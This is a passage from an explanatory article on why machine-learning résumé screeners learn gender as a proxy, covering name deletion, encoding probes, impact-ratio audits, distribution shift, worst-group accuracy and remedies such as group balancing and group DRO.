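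Whether this happens in practice depends on how available gender is compared with evidence of ability, and none of these experiments measured that in résumés. A first name is easy to extract, but so is a degree in computer science. Measuring the bias directly would also require knowing the best possible predictor for the same records. Hermann and colleagues could calculate that predictor because they generated the data, but an employer can only estimate it.

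The right fix depends on why the screener relies on gender. If gender is the most predictive feature in the records, a better training method will produce the same rule, and the company needs different records, labels or inputs. If the records contain more predictive features that the network didn't learn to use, a different training method may find them without new data.

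## Why deleting names and gendered words is not enough

Employers worried about a biased screener often delete names, pronouns and any field marked "gender" from résumés before the model processes them. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reports that earlier work has shown this is generally not enough to prevent discrimination, because other details can reveal which group a person belongs to. How well this finding holds for résumés depends on how much the remaining details reveal about gender.

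### How weak cues add up

Some cues to gender, such as a degree from a women's college, are strong proxies by themselves, but most are much weaker. In one large collection of résumés, for example, the word "volunteered" was associated with women and "intramural" with men, but plenty of men volunteer and plenty of women play intramural sports.

Suppose a résumé contains 21 weak cues. Each points to the right gender 60% of the time, and the cues are independent of each other once the gender is known. A model that goes with the majority is right whenever at least 11 cues point the right way:

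$$\sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{21-k}\approx 0.83$$

| Number of cues | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

Deleting cues therefore works slowly. An employer that finds and removes 10 of the 21 only brings the accuracy down from 83% to 75%.

If some cues are stronger than others, a model can do better than a simple vote by adding up log-odds, as in the earlier example with gender and a programming test. A cue that is right 60% of the time contributes $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, and one that is right 95% of the time contributes 2.94, about seven times as much.

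A screener can learn to prefer men without inferring any applicant's gender. If women were hired less often in the records, every word that is more common on women's résumés weakly predicts "not hired", and training can give each of these words a small negative weight, which together act as a penalty on women.

Cues in real résumés overlap, so together they give less information about gender than the calculation suggests. Someone who went to a women's college may also list its alumnae association, which adds almost nothing to the first cue. Researchers have therefore had to measure how much gender information real text contains.

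### Biographies without names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names from the online biographies they had collected, along with eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". They then trained new models to predict gender from the remaining text. For this test they used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so a model couldn't succeed by assuming that nurses are women. A simple model that used only which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

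The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The researchers could have deleted these too, but they judged it infeasible to remove every word correlated with gender because there were so many. They compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the jury can still hear the candidates' shoes, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

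Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gap between how often the models correctly identified men's and women's occupations, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the correlation between that gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, depending on the model.

The occupation network also gave more attention to the word "women" after the deletions, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for the deleted ones. More surprisingly, a network trained on text without "she" gave the word a lot of attention in new biographies. The researchers attributed this to the network's word embeddings, which came from other text and already contained information about "she". An employer that removes gendered words from its training records but not from new applications could have the same problem.

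### Résumés with more and more removed

Parasurama and Sedoc ran a similar experiment on 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. They paired men with women who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills and about the same experience, which left 174,000 pairs. They then removed more and more information and measured how well a model could still identify gender. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's résumé. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

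| Removed from the résumés | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple word model | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Simple word model | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" and "fraternity" | Simple word model | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Simple word model | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a neural network for long texts | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.78 |
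| Also the 10,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.54 |

Switching to a better model undid most of the progress from the first three rounds of deletion. A better model may be able to infer gender from a résumé when a weaker one can't, so an employer that upgrades its screener can't assume that its old deletion list still works.

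In *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race From Resumes* (2024), an article from Emory University's business school, Parasurama said that removing names "does very little" and gave hobbies as an example of what remains. The experiment suggests that removing names helps a bit more than that, since deleting them with the other identifiers lowered the score more than either of the next two steps. Deleting hobbies made almost no difference to the simple model, perhaps because other words carried the same information.

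Many of the words that most strongly indicate gender also describe someone's work. "Receptionist" and "secretarial" pointed towards women, and "forklift" and "sergeant" towards men. To test how deleting such words affects a screener, Parasurama and Sedoc trained one to predict which applicants got a callback. Its predictions got no worse until the gender score had fallen to about 0.7, after roughly 10,000 deletions. They then got steadily worse, and by the time gender was almost completely hidden, the screener was useless.

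These figures could be too high or too low. The researchers did not retrain the gender model after deleting the features it relied on most, so a newly trained model might detect gender more accurately from the remaining text. They also seem to have tested the screener on edited résumés without retraining it, which probably exaggerated its loss in performance. And if the recruiters favoured men, part of the lost performance may have been agreement with their bias.

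Some overlap between gender and job information is unavoidable. *TaCo* (2023), a paper on removing protected attributes from what a model encodes, reports that guessing gender from occupation alone is correct 62% of the time in De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. Any model that identifies every occupation correctly must therefore reveal at least that much about gender. This overlap should matter less to a company hiring for a single job, because most of its applicants have similar occupations.

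Premise 3 is only that a model can infer gender from a résumé that never states it. These experiments support that well, although the models made many mistakes. But the models were trained specifically to guess gender. A screener has a different task and may not use all the signs of gender that such a model could find.

### Recoverable, encoded and used

People often confuse three claims about gender and a screener. Gender is recoverable if some model could predict it from the résumé. The screener encodes gender if its internal values contain that information, and it uses gender if changing that information would change its scores. A screener must encode gender to use it, but it can encode gender without using it. For example, the word "women's" in "women's chess club captain" might change the screener's internal values but have no effect on its scores.

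Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe. They freeze the trained network and train a small model to predict gender from the network's internal values. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) did this with models trained on the same kind of biographies. The probe was right 90.7% of the time when the biographies were intact and 68.8% after names and pronouns were deleted.

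The paper also tested balancing the training data between men and women instead of deleting words. The models trained on balanced data kept more information about gender, but their predictions of people's occupations were less biased. The paper's explanation is that deletion removes signs of gender but leaves the correlation between gender and occupation in the data, while balancing removes the correlation, so the signs become less useful for predicting occupation.

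A medical study, *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022), separates the information a network encodes from the information it uses. The researchers trained networks to detect conditions such as effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays, without giving the networks the patients' ages. A probe could still predict age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The networks also worked better for some ages than others.

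To test whether encoding age caused the unfairness, the researchers added a second output that predicted age and adjusted training to either encourage or discourage the network from encoding it. They trained 125 versions that encoded age to different degrees. If the network was using age as a shortcut, the versions that encoded it more strongly should have been less fair.

They repeated the test after dropping selected patients from the training data to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion. They then tried it on a model for skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that versions with more encoding were less fair.

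| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, link removed | About none | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Effusion, original data | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Acne | 19 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

The amount of encoding alone was a poor predictor of fairness. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the data were balanced, and by 47% when the link was strong.

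The acne model encoded age strongly and was clearly unfair to older patients, but the researchers found no sign that one caused the other. They suggest that acne may look different on older people or that the labels may be less reliable. However, they could easily have missed a small effect of age. The correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays, and it narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).

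A company that builds its own screener could run the same test if it knows its applicants' gender. A company that licenses one from a vendor usually can't retrain it 125 times, so it has to rely on tests that need only the screener's output.

### Testing the output

The simplest such test compares male and female versions of the same text, as Isley and colleagues did with master's applications. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the biographies they studied and swapped words such as "he" and "she". Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations changed, depending on the model. Nothing else in the text was different, so the swapped words must have caused the changes. However, counting changed predictions can understate the effect on a ranking.

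Swapping gendered words in a résumé does not show what a model would predict if the applicant had been the other gender, because other details, such as clubs and parental leave, might also have been different. A word-swap test therefore can't establish counterfactual invariance, which requires the prediction to stay the same when those details change too.

Swapping the names and pronouns on a résumé can't reveal bias in a screener that deletes them before scoring. The two versions become identical and get the same score, so the screener passes the test however much it marks down "ballet" or a women's college. Testers can also swap subtler cues, but they have to think of them first. Some cues, such as having worked as a receptionist rather than a forklift driver, can't be swapped without changing the applicant's experience.

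Another approach is to compare how often the screener recommends people from each group. American regulators use the impact ratio:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

where $s_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the screener recommends and $s_{\max}$ is the share for the group it recommends most often. Under the "four-fifths rule", a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact and can prompt an investigation. The ratio reflects the effect of every proxy, including those that nobody has thought of.

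The impact ratio doesn't show why a screener recommends one group less often. In the earlier example with accurate but tilted records, a screener that used only the programming test recommended 74% of the men and 26% of the women. Its impact ratio was 0.35, even though it ignored gender. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out bias either. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a screener can mark every woman down and still recommend both groups equally often.

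*UNMASK* describes a way to search for shortcuts without knowing in advance what they are. A language model reads some of the training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. If a pattern also seems to affect the classifier, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

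One study tested classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns that best predicted the labels, the model BERT used nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, used six. One pattern that raised the odds of a label tenfold had no confirmed effect on either model. Two screeners trained on the same hiring records may therefore use different cues.

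In a résumé screener, this method could probably find a penalty on the word "women's", but it could not find a preference for a writing style or a general topic, because a simple true-or-false program can't describe these. The rewriting can also change more than it should. When the researchers checked 100 accepted edits by hand, six no longer matched the original label. In a test on online comments, the method found patterns for six of eight identity groups but missed "male" and "female".

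### When a bias test has spurious cues of its own

Some tests compare how a model responds to real pictures or texts from men and women, but the two sets usually differ in more than gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four photo collections that researchers use to test models for gender bias. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. One given only the background, with the person blacked out, was right 58% to 66% of the time.

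They then made small changes to the pictures that did not affect how people perceived anyone's gender, and ran the bias tests again. One test asked neutral questions, such as whether the person could become a teacher, and measured the difference in "yes" answers between pictures of men and women. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed one model's bias score by 20% on average. When the researchers hid objects in one of the collections, another model went from the least biased to the second most biased. Some of the largest percentage changes may be so large only because the original scores were small.

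Hirota and colleagues conclude that the tests measure responses to these other features instead of gender bias. Suppose a model rates people lower when they are photographed in kitchens, and more of the women than the men are in kitchens. The women then get lower ratings on average, even if the model ignores gender itself. This distorts a study of how the model responds to gender alone, but it is also how a proxy does harm, which matters to an employer. A comparison of real men's and women's résumés has the same ambiguity, so it is worth running alongside a test with paired résumés.

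### How pooled audits missed racial disparities

A test can also mislead because of how the auditor combines the results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real recommendations from pymetrics, which assesses job applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

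With all the applications pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every impact ratio was above 0.8, which agreed with an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers.

When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, however, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to positions where they faced adverse impact. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications would have passed the screening.

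Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how this can happen with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
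|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.17 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.91 |

When hundreds of positions are checked, a few will look unfair by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, and without the correction the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Some real disparities probably went uncounted, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 people had given their race.

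The study is a useful warning about audits, but it is only indirect evidence about gender and résumés. The games contained no names, hobbies or job histories, and very few positions showed adverse impact by gender. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell whether the models were using traces of race or some other difference between the groups.

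Pooling remains a problem for regulation. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example calculation appears to combine a vendor's data across positions and even employers. An auditor who followed that example could have cleared pymetrics using the same data in which the researchers found these disparities.

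## Why the shortcut passes its test and fails on new applicants

A held-out test has the same weakness as a pooled audit: it averages everyone's results together. If most records show strong male candidates and weak female ones, the average mostly reflects people who fit that pattern. Premise 4 is that such a test cannot expose a screener that prefers men, and premise 5 is that the pattern weakens once the company starts using the screener. Neither premise holds in every case.

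### A test drawn from the same records

In the earlier example with 1,000 accurate records, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were good performers, and a programming test classified 80% of people correctly. If the company sets aside 200 of these records at random, they will include roughly 90 good men, 10 poor men, 10 good women and 90 poor women. The rule "recommend every man and no woman" classifies about 180 of them correctly, while a rule that uses only the programming test classifies about 160 correctly.

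A developer who compares the two rules will therefore choose the one that prefers men. A sample of 200 would fail to favour that rule less than 1% of the time. A larger held-out test only makes the developer more confident in the same choice. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, whose shortcuts can stay hidden when the held-out data share the training data's correlation.

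A test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on. Moving the stars and moons exposed a rule based on position, but it would not have exposed one based on counting white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues note that a test with shapes of random sizes would have exposed the pixel-counting rule. Someone has to suspect a particular shortcut before designing a test for it.

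They also describe a model that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. The model would have kept doing well in tests on more scans from the original hospitals.

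### The same rules on new applicants

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the hiring example, we can describe the shift with a single number $r$, the share of people who are either good male candidates or poor female candidates. The rule "recommend every man and no woman" is right about exactly these people, so its accuracy is $r$.

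In the records, $r$ is 90%. Suppose the company matches its rival's parental leave, and the next 1,000 applicants are 250 each of good men, poor men, good women and poor women. The rule's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss, and it rejects all 250 good women. If instead 90% of the women and 10% of the men are good, the rule's accuracy is 10%.

| Rule | Records ($r$ = 90%) | $r$ = 80% | Balanced applicants ($r$ = 50%) | Reversed link ($r$ = 10%) |
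|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend every man and no woman | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Use only the programming test | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Use the programming test, a work sample and gender | 92.8% | 89.6% | 80% | 67.2% |

More women applying does not by itself cause the drop. If twice as many women apply and 10% of them are still good, gender matches the label as often as before. But if 400 more good women join the original 1,000 people, the men-only rule correctly classifies 900 of 1,400, or 64%.

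The last rule in the table is the most accurate one for the records when the company also has a work sample. It recommends men who pass at least one of the two assessments and women who pass both. On balanced applicants, its accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a rule that ignores gender, recommends everyone who passes both and tosses a coin for people who pass only one. But among people who pass only one, the first rule recommends every man and no women, while the second gives everyone the same chance.

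| Group | Correct when the rule uses gender | Correct when the rule ignores gender |
|---|---|---|
| Good men | 96% | 80% |
| Poor men | 64% | 80% |
| Good women | 64% | 80% |
| Poor women | 96% | 80% |
| Everyone, with equal groups | 80% | 80% |

The rule that uses gender rejects 36% of good women and 4% of good men. If the company looked only at the average, it would miss this gap even when testing on perfectly balanced applicants.

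### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers therefore measure accuracy separately in each group, where a group is a combination of a label and a feature, such as "good" and "woman". Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures. It is 0% for the men-only rule, 64% for the rule that uses gender and two assessments, and 80% for the rule that ignores gender.

Worst-group accuracy also limits how much damage a change in the mix of applicants can do. If $q_g$ is the share of applicants in group $g$ and $a_g$ is the accuracy in that group, then

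$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g q_g\,a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g$$

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of applicants, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy no matter how the mix changes. The two are equal only if every applicant belongs to a group with the lowest accuracy.

The guarantee covers only cases where the groups' shares change but the people within each group look the same as before. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this a subpopulation shift. If good female applicants start writing different résumés, $a_g$ can change, in which case the old figure no longer applies.

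Premise 4 is therefore true of the average score but too strong as a claim about held-out records in general. The 200 records in the example include about ten good women, and the men-only rule would recommend none of them. A company that checked these women's records separately would notice this, provided it knew its applicants' gender.

A milder preference is harder to detect with so few people. A screener that recommends 64% of good women will usually recommend four to nine in a sample of ten. A company could see nine and conclude that nothing was wrong. If gender had matched the label perfectly, the records would contain no good women to check.

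### Birds and blond hair

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how far average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can diverge. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. They also used MultiNLI, a text dataset in which a model judges how two sentences relate. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a misleading sign that the sentences contradict each other.

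| Dataset | Smallest group in the training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 (one sentence follows from the other, with a negation word) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training photographs. On test data with the same proportions, a model could misclassify every blond man and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Vitry and colleagues point out that CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, compared with 9,767 women who are not blond.

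Checking each group on the training data would not have revealed the problem either. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, so they had apparently memorised the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, before the network could fit every example, average accuracy on new Waterbirds pictures was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. The average was less than four points below that of the fully trained network, while worst-group accuracy was more than 50 points lower.

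Ordinary training still performs poorly on these datasets, but much better methods exist. In Jo and colleagues' October 2026 comparison, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA, while the best methods reached about 91% on both. Those methods need group labels for at least some examples. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without any group labels.

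Progress on text has been slower. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, ordinary training scored 58.6% on the worst group in the same October comparison, and the best method scored 72.9%. CivilComments is closer to résumé screening than the bird data is, because its misleading cues are mentions of gender, religion and other identities.

We can't predict a particular screener's worst-group accuracy from these figures. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) used only Waterbirds and CelebA, and even there, worst-group accuracy with ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84%.

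### Attorneys and paralegals

The biography experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues is closer to hiring. It used ten pairs of professions, each matching a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. For each pair, the training data contained equal numbers of people from both professions. The model did not receive gender as a separate input, so it had to infer gender from names, pronouns and other wording.

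Gender matched the profession in 99% of one training set and 80% of the other, or about 90% overall if the two sets were the same size. The test contained only people whose gender was less typical for their profession, such as female attorneys and male paralegals. A model that used only gender would score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

The researchers compared ordinary training with invariant training, which discourages a model from relying on features whose link to the label differs between training sets.

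| Pair of professions | Similarity of biographies | Ordinary training | Invariant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | Close | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Professor and psychologist | Close | 22.5% | 79.6% |
| Chiropractor and psychologist | Close | 33.9% | 77.4% |
| Physician and nurse | Close | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| Chiropractor and nurse | Close | 41.9% | 73.6% |
| Rapper and psychologist | Distant | 39.8% | 79.4% |
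| DJ and nurse | Distant | 47.1% | 91.7% |
| Rapper and nurse | Distant | 52.7% | 87.0% |
| DJ and paralegal | Distant | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Rapper and paralegal | Distant | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Average of all ten | | 43% | 79% |

Every wrong answer in this test is the one that gender suggests. The ordinary model was right about only 8.4% of the attorneys and paralegals, so it gave the gendered answer about 92% of the time, although it might have made some of those mistakes without relying on gender. Even if it had been right about every male attorney and every female paralegal, it would have scored only 54% on a balanced set of people, the average of 100% and 8.4%. Invariant training improved the results for every pair of occupations, but the model still did slightly worse than guessing on attorneys and paralegals.

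Similar professions fared worse because the rest of the text contained less to distinguish them. An attorney and a paralegal may both write about litigation and law firms, while a rapper and a nurse share few words.

A supplementary test supports this explanation. The model had to choose among six professions from several fields. When the researchers reversed the link, its accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 70.6%, and just 25.6% of its answers followed gender. But they ran this test only once, and similarity doesn't explain everything, since the model did worse on rappers and psychologists than on chiropractors and nurses.

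Strong and weak applicants for one engineering job are probably hard to tell apart, more like attorneys and paralegals than rappers and nurses, because they list many of the same tools and duties. If so, a screener for a single job faces the riskier of these two cases. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't involve judging how good people were at their work.

The researchers gave a quarter of the training examples false labels, which also made gender more useful as a predictor relative to profession. A model that identified every profession correctly from the text would match only 75% of the training labels, while gender matched about 70%. Real performance ratings contain mistakes too, but how much those mistakes weaken the evidence of ability will vary between companies.

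In another test, they trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive, using data in which Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. With ordinary training, the model classified 75.9% of the original test reviews correctly. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when the researchers inserted the name that fit the training pattern, and fell to 57.4% when they inserted the other name. Only the names had changed, so the model's accuracy depended heavily on whether that pattern still held.

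### If the same managers judge the next applicants

None of these experiments shows that the link between gender and hiring will weaken at a real company, because the researchers broke the links themselves. If the same managers keep preferring men, a screener that uses gender will keep predicting their decisions well.

On test data that keeps the original link, removing the shortcut would look like a mistake. In Grunenwald and colleagues' nine tests with artificial shortcuts, ordinary training beat invariant training every time on such data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. Judged on such data alone, the screener generalises well, and its fault is that it treats women unfairly.

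This objection is correct if the company's goal is to predict its managers' decisions. Most employers would probably say they want to find able people, and for that goal, good agreement with the managers proves little. Whether the screener fails therefore depends on the target, meaning what the company wants its recommendations to predict. The table applies this to the men-only rule on accurate records and to the model trained on unfair managers' decisions.

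| Labels in the records | Target | What happens next | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Ability | The mix of applicants stays the same | Stays at 90% |
| Accurate | Ability | Good women become as common as good men | Falls from 90% to 50% |
| Unfair decisions | Managers' decisions | The same managers decide | Stays at 90% |
| Unfair decisions | Managers' decisions | Fair managers take over | Falls from 90% to 75% |
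| Unfair decisions | Ability | The mix of applicants stays the same | 75% from the start |

Only the two falls in accuracy are failures to generalise in the usual sense. When the company wants to select for ability but trains the screener on unfair decisions, the screener misjudges ability from the start and does no worse on new applicants than on old ones.

The men-only rule rejects every able woman in every row, including those where accuracy stays at 90%. It would do so even if the mix of applicants never changed. Premise 5 is therefore needed to explain why the screener's accuracy drops, but not why it rejects able women.

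Worst-group accuracy can help identify a biased model even when the labels are unfair. The unfair managers hired 50 qualified women, and the model trained on their decisions recommends none of them, so its worst-group accuracy on the hiring record is 0%. A rule that recommends everyone who is qualified scores 56%, because the managers rejected 200 qualified women and the record wrongly counts recommending them as a mistake. The fair rule therefore has the higher worst-group accuracy, although the biased model has the higher average accuracy, 90% to 75%. But if the managers had hired no women, the record would contain no successful women for the company to check.

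### When applicants rewrite their résumés

Applicants can also cause a distribution shift by changing how they write their résumés, even if who applies and who makes the decisions stay the same. In a 2026 survey by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, 71% of candidates said they used AI for their résumés, according to Tom's Guide. Today's résumés may therefore look quite different from those in a screener's training records.

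*Corpus and Baselines for Distinguishing Authentic, AI-Generated, and AI-Enhanced Resumes* (2026) found that AI-generated résumés had shorter, more uniform sentences and fewer contractions, and that authentic résumés varied the most. A classifier could tell authentic, AI-generated and AI-enhanced résumés apart with 95% accuracy. Two commercial AI detectors were only 56% and 25% accurate on the same 420 résumés, so an employer can't easily filter out rewritten ones.

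*Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) tested how rewriting résumés changes candidates' rankings. Three language models rewrote real résumés to suit real job postings, all from before ChatGPT and covering eight occupations. A score for the similarity between résumé and posting stood in for a screener. After one rewrite, other candidates had replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20.

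Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences made claims that the original résumés did not support. Correcting or deleting those sentences removed nearly all of the apparent improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five were still missing from the top. Even honest rewording can therefore change who gets an interview. A screener trained on hiring records is more complex than a similarity score and might react more or less strongly. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found related instability in language models. In one set of tests, AI-polished prose was among the changes that most often flipped their decisions.

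Better writing can also make applicants easier to judge. Horton, an economist, describes a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom received algorithmic writing help. Those who got help were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers showed no sign of being less satisfied with them. Horton's explanation is that clear writing helps employers recognise ability. But those employers may not have been using a screener trained on older résumés written without such help.

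Rewriting résumés with a language model could weaken or strengthen a screener's preference for men. If the model replaces wording that is more common on women's résumés with standard phrases, the screener has fewer traces of gender to use. But if rewriting also makes good and poor applicants sound alike, the remaining traces, such as the name of a women's college, could matter more, as gender did for attorneys and paralegals. To find out, a company would have to measure worst-group accuracy again on rewritten résumés from people whose ability it knows.

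## What breaks the shortcut, and what each remedy assumes

A screener learns to prefer men because gender predicts the label in its records. A company can reweight the records until gender no longer predicts the label, change what training rewards, or retrain a small part of the finished model. Nearly all of these remedies need information that ordinary training doesn't, usually the gender of at least some past applicants. An employer that deletes gender from its files to be fair therefore can't use most of them.

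### Balancing the four groups

The simplest remedy sorts the records into four groups by gender and label, such as good men, poor men, good women and poor women, and makes the groups count equally. Subsampling keeps everyone in the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others. Reweighting keeps every record but gives those in small groups more weight:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

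Here $n_g$ is the number of records in group $g$, and the rest is the formula for ordinary training.

The example with 1,000 accurate records already has equal numbers of men and women, and of good and poor performers, so balancing gender alone or the label alone would change nothing. Once the four combinations of gender and performance count equally, half of the men and half of the women are good performers. Gender then adds nothing to the log-odds, while passing the programming test still adds 1.39. The most accurate rule is to recommend everyone who passed, which is correct for 80% of the people in each group. Subsampling makes the groups equal by discarding 800 of the 1,000 records, because the smallest groups have only 50 people each.

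Balancing also helps with the unfair managers' records, even though it doesn't change their decisions. In the table, each group has a total weight of 1, divided among its applicants. Each row's score is its weight for "hired" divided by its total weight.

| Applicants | Weight for "hired" | Weight for "not hired" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 250/300 = 0.83 | 0/200 = 0 | 100% |
| Unqualified men | 50/300 = 0.17 | 200/200 = 1.00 | 14% |
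| Qualified women | 50/50 = 1.00 | 200/450 = 0.44 | 69% |
| Unqualified women | 0/50 = 0 | 250/450 = 0.56 | 0% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the model now recommends everyone who is qualified and nobody else. This works only because the 50 women the managers hired were all qualified. If 25 of them had been unqualified, all four weights for women would be 0.5, and the women's records would contain no information about which women are qualified. If only 10 had been qualified, the balanced model would prefer unqualified women.

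When the weights tie, the men's records may still help. *Recovering from Biased Data* points out that if the best rule for the advantaged group is also the best rule for the other group, a company can learn it from the advantaged group's records alone. This would mean training a screener only on men to treat women fairly, which assumes that the same evidence indicates ability in both.

Balancing helps less when the screener ranks applicants. Qualified men score 100% and qualified women 69%, so any shortlist of 250 or fewer is still all male. The company could rank men and women separately, but Li and colleagues note that setting interview slots by gender or race often faces legal challenges.

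*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested balancing on four datasets: the bird pictures, the celebrity photographs, the sentence pairs of MultiNLI and the online comments of CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% with ordinary training and 78.8% with subsampling. Group DRO, a more elaborate method, reached 80.5% but took about seven times as long to train.

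Reweighting did almost as well as subsampling, at 78.4%, but it depended more on safeguards against overfitting. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak safeguards, reweighting lost 12 points and subsampling lost 1.5. A large network can fit every training record, and once it has, the weights hardly matter. For a linear model that can separate the labels perfectly, long training provably ends at the same boundary whatever the weights are.

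The most useful result for an employer concerns how to choose among trained models. For every method in the comparison, including ordinary training, the researchers used group labels to pick the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they picked by average accuracy instead, the subsampled models' worst-group accuracy fell to 68.4%, below that of ordinary training with the model chosen by worst-group accuracy. A company that knows the gender of only some past applicants may therefore gain more by using those applicants' records to compare models than by balancing its training data.

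### Minimising the worst group's loss

Balancing fixes the weights in advance according to group size, although a large group can also be hard to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues define its goal as the lowest possible loss in whichever group is doing worst:

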